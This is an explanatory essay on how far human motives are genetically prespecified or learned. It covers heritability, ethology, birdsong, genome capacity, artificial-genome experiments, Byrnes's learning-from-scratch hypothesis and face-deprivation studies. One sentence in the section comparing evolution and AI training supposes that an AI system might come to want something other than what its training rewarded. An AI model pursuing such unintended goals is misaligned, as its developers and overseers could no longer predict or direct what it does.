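# How much of human motivation is genetically prespecified and how much is learned from experience

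## What does it mean for a motive to be innate, learned or heritable?

Human motivation is the set of drives, wants and aversions that move people to act. Some motives, such as hunger, appear in every healthy person, while others, such as a taste for a certain dish, depend on where a person grew up and what happened there. People have long debated how much of motivation is set in advance. Rationalist and empiricist philosophers argued over a version of this question, and Darwin made it a matter for biology by treating instincts as products of evolution. Psychologists then tried to list the human instincts but could not agree, partly because they used the word "instinct" to mean different things. William James named about forty in 1890, and by 1921 other writers' lists ranged from two to 110, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired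 Characteristics* (2009). Writers since then have used the word "innate" just as inconsistently.

### The parts of one motive

Suppose a woman who has not eaten since morning wants the lentil soup at a café near her office. Her body is short of energy. This is a need, a physical state that would exist even if she felt nothing. She also feels hunger, which is an innate drive, meaning a motive whose goal or triggering signal comes from genetically guided development and does not have to be learned. When she eats, her brain produces a reward signal, which marks an outcome as good or bad and so trains later behaviour. Years of these signals have made her want this soup in particular. This is a learned want, a desire for a specific thing that comes from the individual's experience. Her plan is to get to the café before it closes at two. If it is already closed when she arrives, she will drop the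 plan but still want the soup.

The reward signal comes from a reward function, the rule that determines how much reward each situation produces. Under this rule, for example, food produces more reward when a person is hungry than when they are full. Two people can share a reward function and still want different dishes because they have encountered different foods. So a want that varies between countries may still come from a reward function that everyone has.

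Four brain regions matter for what follows. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors bodily states such as energy, water and temperature and helps to correct them. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, runs breathing and many reflexes. The cortex, the folded outer sheet, handles most object recognition, language and planning. The striatum, which lies beneath the cortex, helps to select actions and receives heavy input from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that carries much of the brain's reward signal. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety, argues in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) that the cortex and striatum, about 80% of the human brain by volume, start out useless and have to learn everything they do. He argues that the hypothalamus and brainstem work from birth.

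### Why heritable does not mean innate

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. As a fraction:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

Heritability measures differences among people, so it is a poor guide to what genes build. Ned Block's *How heritability misleads about race* (1995) illustrates this with the number of fingers on a hand. In any normal environment, genes lead to five fingers on each hand in almost everyone. When people have a different number, the cause is usually an accident or a problem in the womb, such as the damage caused by the drug thalidomide. Nearly all the variance is therefore environmental, and the heritability of finger number is almost certainly very low.

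Conversely, a trait can be heritable without being genetically specified. When only women wore earrings, the difference between wearers and non-wearers matched a difference in chromosomes, XX against XY, so wearing earrings was highly heritable. The cause was custom, which treated people differently according to a trait that genes do determine. When men began wearing earrings, the heritability presumably fell, though nobody's DNA had changed. Block's less contrived example is that if musical talent is heritable and talented children get more lessons, then the number of lessons a child receives is heritable too.

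A motive can be innate without being heritable, or heritable without being innate. Thirst is as innate as anything in human psychology, but everyone feels it, so there is no variation in whether people feel it for genes to explain. A liking for a new hobby could be quite heritable if the hobby appeals to people of a certain temperament and temperament varies with genes. Heritability estimates from twin studies of values also describe differences within a population, so a high estimate does not mean that a value is innate.

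Heritability also doesn't measure how much of one person's trait comes from genes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that it makes no sense to ask how many of a six-foot man's inches came from his genes and how many from his environment, because neither would have produced any height alone. Likewise, the woman's desire for soup can't be split into genetic and environmental percentages. But one can still ask which features of it would have differed if her genes or her childhood had been different.

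### Accounts of innateness and their counterexamples

If heritability can't define "innate", the term needs another definition. Matteo Mameli and Patrick Bateson counted twenty-six candidates in the scientific and philosophical literature and thought eight of them worth keeping.

An innate trait can't be defined simply as one the individual did not learn, though that is the most natural definition, because brain injury can also produce unlearned traits. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, reportedly showed new personality traits after an iron rod passed through his skull. He did not learn them, but nobody would call them innate. The philosopher Richard Samuels tried to fix the definition by adding that the trait must develop under conditions normal for the species, which raises the problem of defining "normal".

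That problem also applies to the idea that a trait is innate if it develops reliably across environments. People everywhere learn by drinking that water quenches thirst, and they acquire a typical set of gut bacteria from outside the body. Both develop about as reliably as any human trait. The idea also faces the opposite difficulty, since some of the best evidence for innateness comes from animals that develop a behaviour in very abnormal surroundings, such as isolation from the egg onward.

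Defining "innate" as "present at birth" has two problems. Most people would count the changes in body and desire at puberty as innate, though they happen about a dozen years after birth. A trait can also be present at birth because of earlier experience. Ducklings respond to their mother's assembly call soon after hatching, but *Development of Communication Behaviour* recounts the biologist Gilbert Gottlieb's finding that this response depends on their having heard their own calls while still in the egg.

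These distinctions matter because people tend to confuse them. In questionnaires about birdsong, biologists, psychologists and linguists were as ready as lay people to call a song innate based on a single feature: that experience does not alter it, that all members of the species sing it, or that it serves a purpose, though the samples of scientists were small. A reader who learns that a motive is universal may likewise conclude that upbringing cannot change it, which is a separate claim and often false. Some philosophers would drop the word "innate" altogether. Northcott and Piccinini, in *Conceived This Way*, defend it but treat innateness as a matter of degree. On their account, a trait is innate to the extent that its causes lay within the organism at its origin.

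A narrower test is enough for motives. An innate drive may need experience to develop, such as food, warmth and perhaps the sound of one's own voice, as long as learning does not supply its goal or its trigger. Sexual desire at fourteen can pass this test, unlike the belief about water.

### Lorenz, Lehrman and the pecking chick

A dispute in the 1950s did much to shape the narrower test. Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist, helped found ethology, the study of animal behaviour as a product of evolution. He had described behaviours that all members of a species perform in the same way and without practice. For example, a greylag goose hooks a stray egg with her bill and rolls it back to the nest. Lorenz's rule, as Ariew (1996) puts it, was that what is not learned is innate. Daniel Lehrman, an American psychologist, attacked the rule in 1953.

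Lehrman used the example of newly hatched chicks, whose pecking seems instinctive because it begins at once. He cited the Chinese psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo, who had traced pecking back to movements in the egg. The embryo's heartbeat makes its head bob, and Kuo thought the later pecking was an after-effect of this movement. If so, pecking has a developmental history, and calling it "innate" had discouraged people from looking for one. Lehrman argued more generally that behaviour develops at each stage from the interaction between the animal's current state and its current environment, never from the genes alone.

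Lorenz replied at length in 1965. Browne's *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* shows that he made a large concession, accepting that no behaviour, taken as a whole, is innate. But he still asked why behaviour fits the world. Pecking gets a chick fed, which on Kuo's account is a lucky accident. Lorenz thought such a fit required information about the world, in this case about grain, which a heartbeat could not supply even if it set the chick's head moving. In his view, that information could have reached the animal only through natural selection acting on its ancestors or through learning in its own life.

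Lorenz seems to have had the stronger argument here, although ancestors can also pass on information by means other than genes. For example, nest temperature determines the sex of the young in many reptiles, and natural selection has shaped how parents build the nest.

The two men also disagreed about method. Ethologists relied on the deprivation experiment, in which the experimenter raises an animal without the chance to learn a particular thing, then tests whether it behaves as though it knew. Dennis Senchuk, in *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors* (online 2023), gives Lorenz's own example, a stickleback (a small fish) that has never had the chance to find out that its rivals have red bellies. If it responds correctly to the first red belly it meets, it did not learn the response from red bellies. Lehrman objected that the experiment rules out only the experience the animal was denied,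 and not any of the experience it still had. Niko Tinbergen, Lorenz's closest colleague, came to agree that one may state the result only in negative terms. The result also depends on when the deprivation starts. Senchuk imagines a chick that acquired its pecking response to red spots inside the egg, which an experimenter who began with the hatchling would wrongly record as innate.

But a negative result is often what one wants. Lorenz meant to remove only the relevant experience, which for a motive is usually easy to identify. Browne retells a natural version of the experiment from the biologist Ernst Mayr. In one stream system on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State, male sticklebacks have had black bellies for about 8,000 years. When a female from that population was offered a black male and a red one, she chose the red male five times out of six. She could not have learned this preference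 from the males around her.

### Behaviour, goal, reward signal or learning rule

The stickleback inherits a preference, while the goose inherits something closer to a complete movement. Genes can therefore influence a motive at different points, and birdsong shows this range especially well.

The Eastern phoebe, an American flycatcher, sings its normal song even when it grows up alone, so its genes come close to specifying the behaviour itself.

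Byrnes describes a different bird, which he says he made up. Its genes give it a brainstem that can recognize a good song but no instructions for singing one. The bird tries sounds at random, a reward signal marks those that are closer to a good song, and a learning algorithm gradually finds the song. Every adult of the species ends up singing it, and it would be right to call the song innate, even though each bird learned it by trial and error.

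Real sparrows come fairly close to this. *Nature, nurture and the instinct to learn* (Marler, 1999) describes song sparrows and swamp sparrows that Marler and a colleague took from the wild as eggs and raised by hand in isolation. Their songs were slower and simpler than wild ones, but sparrows that cannot hear themselves produce songs with hardly any structure. An isolated bird with intact hearing has no model to copy, so it must be correcting its own voice against some standard it already has. This inherited standard is incomplete, but hearing recordings of normal song at the right age is enough to supply the rest.

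The same birds show why it is a mistake to label a whole behaviour "learned" or "innate". A wild song sparrow has ten or twelve song types and a swamp sparrow about three. Isolation cut both repertoires roughly in half, so repertoire size depends on experience. The song sparrows still had about three times as many types as the swamp sparrows, so repertoire size also depends on inheritance. Marler compared twelve features of song, and in all twelve the species differed in the same direction whether or not the birds had a model to copy.

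Experience supplies more of the goal in the zebra finch. A young male memorises an adult tutor's song and then practises alone, without outside reward, until he can reproduce it. *Correctness is its own reward* treats this as a case in which the learner has to construct its own internal reward function. A plausible location for the reward signal is a dopamine-producing area of the finch's brain, where *Integrative neural mechanisms for social communication of learned vocal behavior* describes activity that tracks the errors the bird hears in its own singing. Genes largely contribute a rule for choosing and copying a model, and the rule can misfire. A zebra finch that grows up in a strawberry finch's nest will copy the strawberry finch's song accurately, according to *Mechanisms of Cultural Evolution in the Songs of Wild Bird Populations*. By contrast, flycatcher nestlings hatched and raised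 by foster parents of a related species still favour their own species' song, as *Divergence in expression of a singing-related neuroplasticity gene* notes.

Innate learning rules also shape appetites. The psychologist John Garcia found that a rat that falls ill will afterwards avoid the taste and smell of an unfamiliar food it ate hours earlier, but learns to avoid sights and sounds from the same period much less readily. Reviewers at first didn't believe this, because the prevailing theory held that an animal could associate any stimulus with any outcome if the two occurred close together. If the woman's soup had once made her ill, she might now find its smell revolting. Her aversion to lentils would be learned, but her tendency to associate the illness with the food rather than with the café's wallpaper would be innate.

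### Two comparisons with AI training

The question entered the debate about AI because developers cannot fully predict what a trained system will pursue, and people have looked to human beings for a precedent. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well. The evolution comparison likens this to natural selection shaping a species. Selection favoured genes that left many descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception, and an AI system might similarly come to want something other than what its training rewarded. The lifetime comparison likens training to a person's learning from birth onward, and on this view researchers should study how a reward function and an upbringing together produce an adult's wants. Which comparison fits better depends partly on what an infant starts with. A new network starts with random numbers and produces nothing useful,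 and Byrnes describes the cortex at birth in the same way. If genes specify mainly reward functions and learning rules, childhood is much like a training run. If genes specify many wants in detail, the lifetime comparison leaves out much of what shapes human motives, because it happened before birth.

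## How much information about motives could the genome hold?

Most of what an infant inherits passes through its genome, so the genome's capacity limits how much about its motives can be set in advance. The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits to record, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. The capacity is therefore at most

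3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits,

or about 750 megabytes. People carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are nearly identical, so the second adds little.

### The gap between genome and brain

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, estimated how much information it would take to list every connection in a human brain. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. Each has at least 10³ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, which makes about 10¹⁴ in all. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The full list would need

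10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, meaning a factor of at least a million, which is slightly too high on these figures.

The estimate assumes any neuron can connect to any other, although many connections are local. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* allowed only eight bits for each connection, four for choosing among nearby cells and four for the connection's strength. The total is still more than 130,000 times the genome's capacity.

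Much of the genome may also do nothing useful. One way to find the functional part is to look for stretches where natural selection removes mutations. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* puts this part at 8.2%, or about 253 million letters. They could hold some 500 million bits, which widens the gap to a factor of about 7 million. Other evolutionary studies put the share between 3% and 15%, according to *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, which gives a gap of between 20 million and 4 million. The ENCODE project, a large effort to map the genome's activity, reported 80%, but it counted almost any stretch that showed biochemical activity, whether or not losing it would do harm. Functional DNA also has to build the rest of the body, so the share available for wiring the brain is smaller still.

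Some animals have no such gap. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table with one bit for every possible pair would take about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, so it could specify every connection, and the worm's wiring is largely the same from one individual to the next. A mammal's genome is too small to specify every connection in its brain, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck.

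### Zador's case for compressed instincts

Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate and that the genome stores it in compressed form, as rules for wiring a brain.

Zador's argument starts from how quickly animals become competent. One artificial system for answering questions about images trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child would need to receive one labelled example every second, day and night, for almost four months to get that many, and children don't receive labels at that rate. Learning without labels might make up some of the difference, but a colt walks within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, which leaves little time for any learning. Zador also cites cross-fostering, in which parents of another line or species raise the young. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and a mouse raised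 by a foster mother of the other species still digs the kind of burrow its biological parents dig.

Selection should often favour such a head start. Zador imagines a species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and a rival that starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If both end up equally good, the rival is outcompeted because fewer of its young survive the month. Learning is an advantage when conditions change within a lifetime or vary from place to place. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it would still have to learn where the local groves are.

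Wiring rules can be very short. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size. The cortex seems to repeat a similar circuit many times, so one description might serve for all the copies. Zador thinks such wiring often works as scaffolding for later learning. Rats have neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. These neurons produce a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest, but the contents of the map depend on where the pup has been.

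Zador also suggests that a tight limit may be useful, because it forces evolution to find general rules. He cites a lungfish whose genome is more than 40 times the size of the human one as evidence that the limit could have been looser. The lungfish is weak evidence if most DNA does nothing, since a larger genome need not contain more instructions.

The case for innate behaviour is much stronger for spiders and mice than for people. Zador accepts that humans are an outlier, since they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. His examples also mostly concern what animals do, and often leave unclear what the animals want. For example, cross-fostering can't show whether the deer mouse inherited a set of digging movements or a liking for a certain kind of tunnel.

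### An artificial genome

It is easy to see how a simple rule could produce a grid, but harder to see how one could produce an ability as specific as a spider's web-building. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested the idea on artificial neural networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). These networks consist of units joined by connections, and their abilities depend on the strength of each connection.

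The researchers used a large network to perform a task and a much smaller "genomic" network to generate the large one's connections. Each unit in the large network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the surface molecules that help growing neurons find their targets. The genomic network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair sets all the connections in the large network. The genomic network has too few adjustable numbers to store every strength separately, so it has to capture patterns in them.

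Training alternates between the two. The large network starts with random connections and practises the task for a while. The genomic network then learns to reproduce the resulting connections as closely as it can, and its approximation becomes the large network's next starting point. For the image tasks the researchers repeated this cycle 500 times. The goal was to minimise

J = E₀(G) + λH(G),

where G is the artificial genome, E₀ is the error of the network it builds before that network has had any practice, H is the complexity of the genome, and λ sets how heavily complexity counts against accuracy. In practice they chose a size for the genome and then reduced the error.

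| Task | Adjustable numbers in the large network | Compression | Performance before any learning | Performance after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| The same, with a smaller genome | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories (CIFAR-10) | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
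| Playing the video game BeamRider | about 3.3 million | up to about 3,500-fold | close to the trained level | – |
| Making a simulated cheetah run (HalfCheetah) | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | close to the trained level | – |

Guessing would score 10% on either image task. The digit network's accuracy fell to that level when the researchers shuffled the generated connections, so its ability depended on their arrangement.

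In the cheetah task, networks that learned from a random start often moved forward in odd ways, such as sliding on their backs, while the compressed networks ran normally. The compressed networks also adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half. Compression seems to have favoured solutions that still work when conditions change.

The compressed networks started ahead of the others but then learned no faster. A genome from the digit task slightly slowed the learning of a similar task with pictures of clothing, though the one from the photograph task helped with reading house numbers. The researchers acknowledge that their training method is unrealistic, because it writes the results of practice back into the genome, which natural selection can't do. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation based on canonical cell* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Stöckl,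 Lang and Maass that avoided this problem by running an evolutionary search over the probabilities that cells of one type connect to cells of another. The resulting networks had some innate ability to compute and to control movement.

The highest compression ratio in these tests was in the thousands, and a human brain would need one in the hundreds of thousands or more. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the ratio can rise with the size of the network, because the length of each unit's label grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. Its genomic network generated the links between copies of a repeated module and stayed almost the same size as the memory tasks got harder, while training the links directly took more and more adjustable numbers.

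The experiments are good evidence that a small genome can encode skills. Their main limitation for understanding motivation is that they did not test whether it can also encode motives. The researchers supplied the goals from outside the network, through the game's score and a reward for forward speed.

### From a small genome to learned motives

The commenter who redid the arithmetic concluded that at least 99.999% of the information in a human brain comes from the environment or builds up during development. The calculation is right, but it does not follow that 99.999% of motivation is learned.

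A short program can produce a very large structure. For example, a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can have only ten rules and still run for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. Kolmogorov complexity, the standard measure of information here, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. *Complexity and Intelligence* explains that, by this measure, a program's output is no more complex than the program, however intricate it looks. A brain that grew from the genome by fixed rules alone would therefore contain at most about 6 billion bits of information, even if it had 10¹⁴ synapses. This bound limits how many different brains the genes could specify, but not how elaborate any one of them could be.

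Real brains contain more information than that, but some of the excess comes from chance. If a rule connected each neuron to a random tenth of its neighbours, recording those connections would take a huge number of bits, none of which would come from learning. Most of those bits would probably have no effect on what a person wants.

Genes can also leave out anything that the surroundings reliably provide. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, have long argued this. *The Second Law of Thermodynamics Is the First Law of Psychology* (Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett, 2003) describes stable features of the environment as a second inheritance, which selection coordinates with the genes. In Kolmogorov's terms, the genome needs to hold only K(brain | environment), the information needed to describe the brain when the environment is already available. This may be far less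 than K(brain), the information needed to describe the brain in full.

In the LessWrong post's example, parents reliably show their children pictures of bears, and every child acquires the concept of a bear although no gene describes one. The post's author would call this compressed encoding, while most people would call it learning. A motive that every child acquired this way would still be learned rather than innate. But if genes specify only a crude trigger, a normal childhood can fill in the detail. This works only for things that stayed the same over many generations, such as gravity or the presence of a mother.

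Animals can also develop a complex ability without much practice at it. Tooby and colleagues cite voles that grew up in cages 4,000 times smaller than a normal home range and still navigated as well as their wild-caught parents.

### Room for drives

Specifying a set of drives takes far less information than a complete wiring diagram, because a drive can be stated briefly. In a *Book review* about the hypothalamus, Byrnes gives an example in pseudocode, an informal version of program code: if the animal is about to starve, reduce its sex drive, increase its tolerance of pain, make it feel hungry and raise the reward for eating. His "low-confidence" guess is that a reasonably full description of the human hypothalamus in this form would take a few thousand lines. He has also guessed that the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines and everything an adult likes and desires would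 take millions or billions, though nobody has written out either list.

These figures are guesses, but they can still be compared with the genome's capacity. Suppose a line takes 400 bits, or about 50 characters of plain text. Five thousand lines would take 2 million bits, less than half a percent of the 500 million in the part of the genome that selection appears to preserve. A million lines would take 400 million bits, which would just fit in that part. A billion lines would take more than 60 times the capacity of the entire genome. So at the low end of Byrnes's range, capacity alone does not rule out a genome that lists adult desires, though the list would leave little room for anything else.

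The comparison is loose, partly because pseudocode omits the machinery that detects starvation and carries out the response, which genes must also build. The number of genes is no better a guide. *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI*, in Quanta Magazine, gives about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, but hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions of enhancers, stretches of DNA that help control when and where genes are active. The same few genes can therefore take part in many different circuits.

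The bound excludes an arbitrary list of billions of adult desires with no pattern to compress. The woman in the previous section could not have inherited her desire for the lentil soup at one café, mainly because the café did not exist when selection was shaping her ancestors' genes. A rich set of drives would fit easily, including many that apply only under particular conditions, but genes would still need a way to connect these drives to things the brain has yet to learn. The bound is consistent with twenty innate drives or several hundred.

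## Does the cortex have to learn everything it does?

The genome has room for a large set of innate drives, but that doesn't tell us where in the brain they could be. Byrnes thinks most of the brain contains none of them. In the January 2026 revision of *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. If he is right, evolution could not have put a fear of snakes or a liking for company directly into the cortex. Any such drive would have to start in the small part of the brain that doesn't learn from scratch.

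### What the hypothesis claims

A part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance and become useful only through learning during the animal's lifetime. Byrnes compares such a part to a memory store, which is useless until something is stored in it.

Byrnes applies this to the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, which he calls the learning subsystem. He defines the cortex broadly, to include the hippocampus (important for remembering events) and part of the amygdala (important for fear). The cortex and striatum make up the 80% already mentioned, and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, adds about 10%. The hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few smaller structures form the steering subsystem, which holds innate drives and reflexes. Byrnes put the learning share at 96% until 2024, when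 he took out the thalamus, a relay station for the senses, and the pallidum, a region next to the striatum. He also expects to find minor exceptions.

On Byrnes's account, genes give the learning subsystem its learning rules, its rules for producing outputs, its large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns and at what ages. The hypothesis therefore differs from the old idea of the mind as a blank slate. It would still hold if 50,000 patches of cortex each had a different learning rule. Similarly, a common type of image-recognition network has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, which makes some patterns much easier to learn than others, but the network still has to be trained before it can recognise anything.

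Learning from scratch is also narrower than plasticity, which covers any lasting change in the brain that follows from particular conditions. For example, a connection in the mouse hypothalamus strengthens as the mouse wins fights, making it more aggressive. This involves perhaps one adjustable quantity, and genes determine its function. A learning algorithm may adjust millions of quantities, and what they come to represent depends on the input. So Byrnes can accept that the hypothalamus changes with experience, and changes in the cortex are only weak evidence for his view.

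### Uniform cortex and random wiring

Two of Byrnes's arguments concern how the cortex and cerebellum are built. The first starts from cortical uniformity, the idea that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. Most of the human cortex has six layers of cells and some older parts have three, with a fairly smooth gradation between them. Byrnes takes this as a sign of one algorithm with different settings, since two unrelated algorithms would have no useful halfway versions. But different areas of the adult cortex do very different things, including vision, language and planning. If the algorithm is the same everywhere, these differences must come from what each area receives and learns. Similarly, artificial networks of a single design can learn to produce text, images or robot movements.

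People still disagree about how uniform the cortex is. A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that cortical areas differ in thickness and in how they develop, and Byrnes cites a map that distinguishes 180 areas. He regards these as differences in settings and wiring.

Uniformity is also weaker evidence for learning than he suggests. Two networks with the same design can have quite different abilities if their connection strengths differ, so two patches of cortex could look alike and still have different abilities from the start. The genome would have to specify those strengths. The genomic bottleneck makes that difficult, although the artificial genomes of Shuvaev and colleagues did it for much smaller networks.

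The second argument concerns granule cells, which are tiny neurons. The adult human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. They combine incoming signals in a huge number of ways, so two similar situations produce clearly different patterns of activity. Byrnes thinks the fine wiring is random, so that chance decides which cell in a small cluster connects to which nearby input. Random mixing would produce these distinct patterns well, and the genome seems too small to specify 50 billion sets of connections individually. Genetically identical fruit flies also differ in the wiring of cells that appear to serve the same function. If the wiring is random, genes can't encode in advance what activity in a given cell will mean, so the neurons that receive its signals have to learn it.

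This argument works well for the cerebellum but less well for the cortex. The commenter pointed out that neighbouring cells in the cortex's main input layer tend to respond to similar things. Even if their onward connections were locally random, the next layer would receive a fairly predictable signal, which genes could exploit. The commenter added that these connections aren't random in mature animals. Learning might have removed an earlier randomness, but the mature wiring is no evidence that it ever existed.

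### What cell types suggest

Newer evidence comes from atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons into types by the genes active in each cell. Chen and Macosko (2026) point out in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that the atlases found the greatest variety of types in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially varied, and one estimate gave it as many as 1,000 types. The cortex and cerebellum have most of the brain's neurons, but they repeat largely the same types from place to place.

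Chen and Macosko describe the pattern as a power law,

T ∝ Nᵃ,

where T is the number of cell types in a region and N is its number of neurons. In the learning subsystem the exponent a is below 1, so types increase more slowly than neurons. In the steering subsystem it is above 1, so types increase faster. To take illustrative values, with a = 0.5 a region with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many types, and with a = 1.2 it would have about 250 times as many.

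Their explanation is that the cortex grows by copying a standard unit, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network without rewriting its code. The hypothalamus and brainstem grow by adding new circuits for particular jobs. Swallowing, for example, requires a circuit that activates dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinates them with breathing so that food stays out of the airway. An animal that had to learn this by trial and error could choke to death.

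The paper's acknowledgements thank Byrnes for "the inspiration for the subsystem concept" and for help with the writing, so its agreement with him adds little evidence for the two subsystems. The atlases are better evidence because several groups published them in 2023 and they agree on where the variety is.

These results support the claim that evolution put more specialised design into the steering subsystem. They are less informative about whether the cortex starts out useless, because genes can guide connections using a cell's position or chemical gradients without creating a new cell type. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay sympathetic to Byrnes, cites the same finding in his favour but calls his theory "far from validated in its details".

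### Newborns move without their cortex

If the cortex is useless at birth, something else must produce any useful behaviour in a newborn. In *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) argue that the brainstem produces it. In their view, the human cortex has no control over the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and begins to gain it between three and six months.

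Much of the evidence comes from electrical stimulation of the motor cortex, the strip that directs voluntary movement in adults. In kittens less than 60 days old, stimulation produced a movement at only 5% of the sites tested. The figure reached the adult level of about 67% only at 81 to 90 days, several weeks after weaning. In rats, the motor cortex connects to the spinal cord within days of birth but plays no part in movement for at least three more weeks. During that time its cells fire after a movement begins, which suggests they are receiving sensations from the limb, not controlling it.

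Strokes provide a natural version of the same experiment in human infants. A stroke that damages an adult's motor cortex often causes immediate paralysis, but a similar stroke around the time of birth causes no detectable movement problem at first, and the disability usually takes at least six months to appear.

Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, propose instead that the young cortex influences behaviour weakly from the start and more strongly over the first year. They acknowledge that their proposal goes well beyond the existing data, and they think Blumberg and Adolph's view does too.

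Byrnes's hypothesis predicts the late start of cortical control, but so do other hypotheses. The cortex could contain a good deal of innate knowledge and still have no effect on behaviour until its connections to the muscles mature. The late start does mean that a newborn needn't be using its cortex when it roots for the breast or turns towards a sound, so these abilities don't count against Byrnes's hypothesis.

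### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

A more direct approach is to change the input to a piece of cortex. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur did this with ferrets in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000). They removed the normal input to the auditory part of the thalamus at birth, and fibres from the eye grew into it, so the auditory cortex developed with signals from the eye instead of the ear.

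In normal visual cortex, many cells respond best to edges at a particular angle. Cells with the same preference cluster together, and the clusters fan out around central points like the blades of a pinwheel. The rerouted auditory cortex developed pinwheels too, and its cells were just as selective for angle. But its map was less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in visual cortex. Its longer-range wiring had also changed. When the researchers injected a tracer at one spot, it marked about 12 patches of connected cells, rather than the four found in normal auditory cortex. Visual cortex has the same number, about 12.

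*Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (Mind Hacks, 2006) describes a related experiment that tested whether such animals see or hear with this cortex. The researchers rerouted only one half of each ferret's brain. They taught the ferrets to go left for a light on the normal side and right for a sound, then showed a light to the rerouted side. The ferrets went left, so they treated it as a light rather than a sound.

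These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that genes fix each cortical area's job. They fit Byrnes's view well, and so does the untidy map, since he expects each area to keep some of its inherited wiring. But early vision and early hearing both involve finding local patterns in signals from a sheet of receptors, so auditory cortex may be an unusually good substitute for visual cortex. The experiments don't show whether the parts of the cortex that handle language or social life are as interchangeable.

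### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Faces are a harder test, because they matter so much to primates that an innate face area would not be surprising. Adult monkeys and humans have patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects, in much the same places in each individual. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques from birth without letting them see faces. Their caretakers wore welders' masks and played with them several times a day, and a curtain hid other monkeys from view.

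Brain scans showed no consistent face patches in these animals, while four normally raised monkeys all had them. The deprived monkeys did have patches for hands, bodies and scenes, in roughly the usual places. When shown photographs, they looked more at the hands, whereas the normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces.

Arcaro and colleagues suggest how face patches could form in the same place in each animal without a gene for faces. A newborn monkey's visual cortex already contains a map of the visual field, with separate regions for the centre of gaze and the edges. Infants look straight at faces, so faces keep activating the central part of the map, where the active connections strengthen and cluster. Scenes extend to the edges of vision, so scene patches form in the part of the map for the edges. People who can read also have a patch for written text in a predictable location,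 although writing is too recent for that patch to have evolved.

Arcaro and colleagues say that nobody had found a face area in monkeys at birth, in reply to the possible objection that the deprived monkeys were born with one that withered from disuse. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reports that face patches emerged gradually in scans of four normally raised infants, two of which were followed closely from ten days of age to more than two years. But the deprived monkeys never fully caught up when they later saw faces, according to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, so there may be a critical period for learning faces. A critical period would fit Byrnes's view that genes set when each area learns.

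Researchers separately dispute whether monkeys are born wanting to look at faces. *Face processing in animal models* cites evidence that Japanese macaques preferred faces after months without seeing any, but Arcaro and colleagues say the preference was not statistically significant in the deprived animals. Byrnes doesn't need to take a side, since a crude face detector in the brainstem would be consistent with his hypothesis.

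The study included only three deprived animals, but the difference was large and recurred from scan to scan. The study is probably the best single piece of evidence that a specialised cortical area can depend on experience.

### Selective responses in infants and blind people

Some of the evidence that the cortex does not have to learn everything comes from human infants. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kosakowski and colleagues, who found cortical responses selective for faces, scenes and bodies in infants. Liu and colleagues also cite scans of infants aged six months or younger that show networks for language, attention and social perception organised much as in adults. They conclude that the cortex starts out similar to an adult's in its layout and functions.

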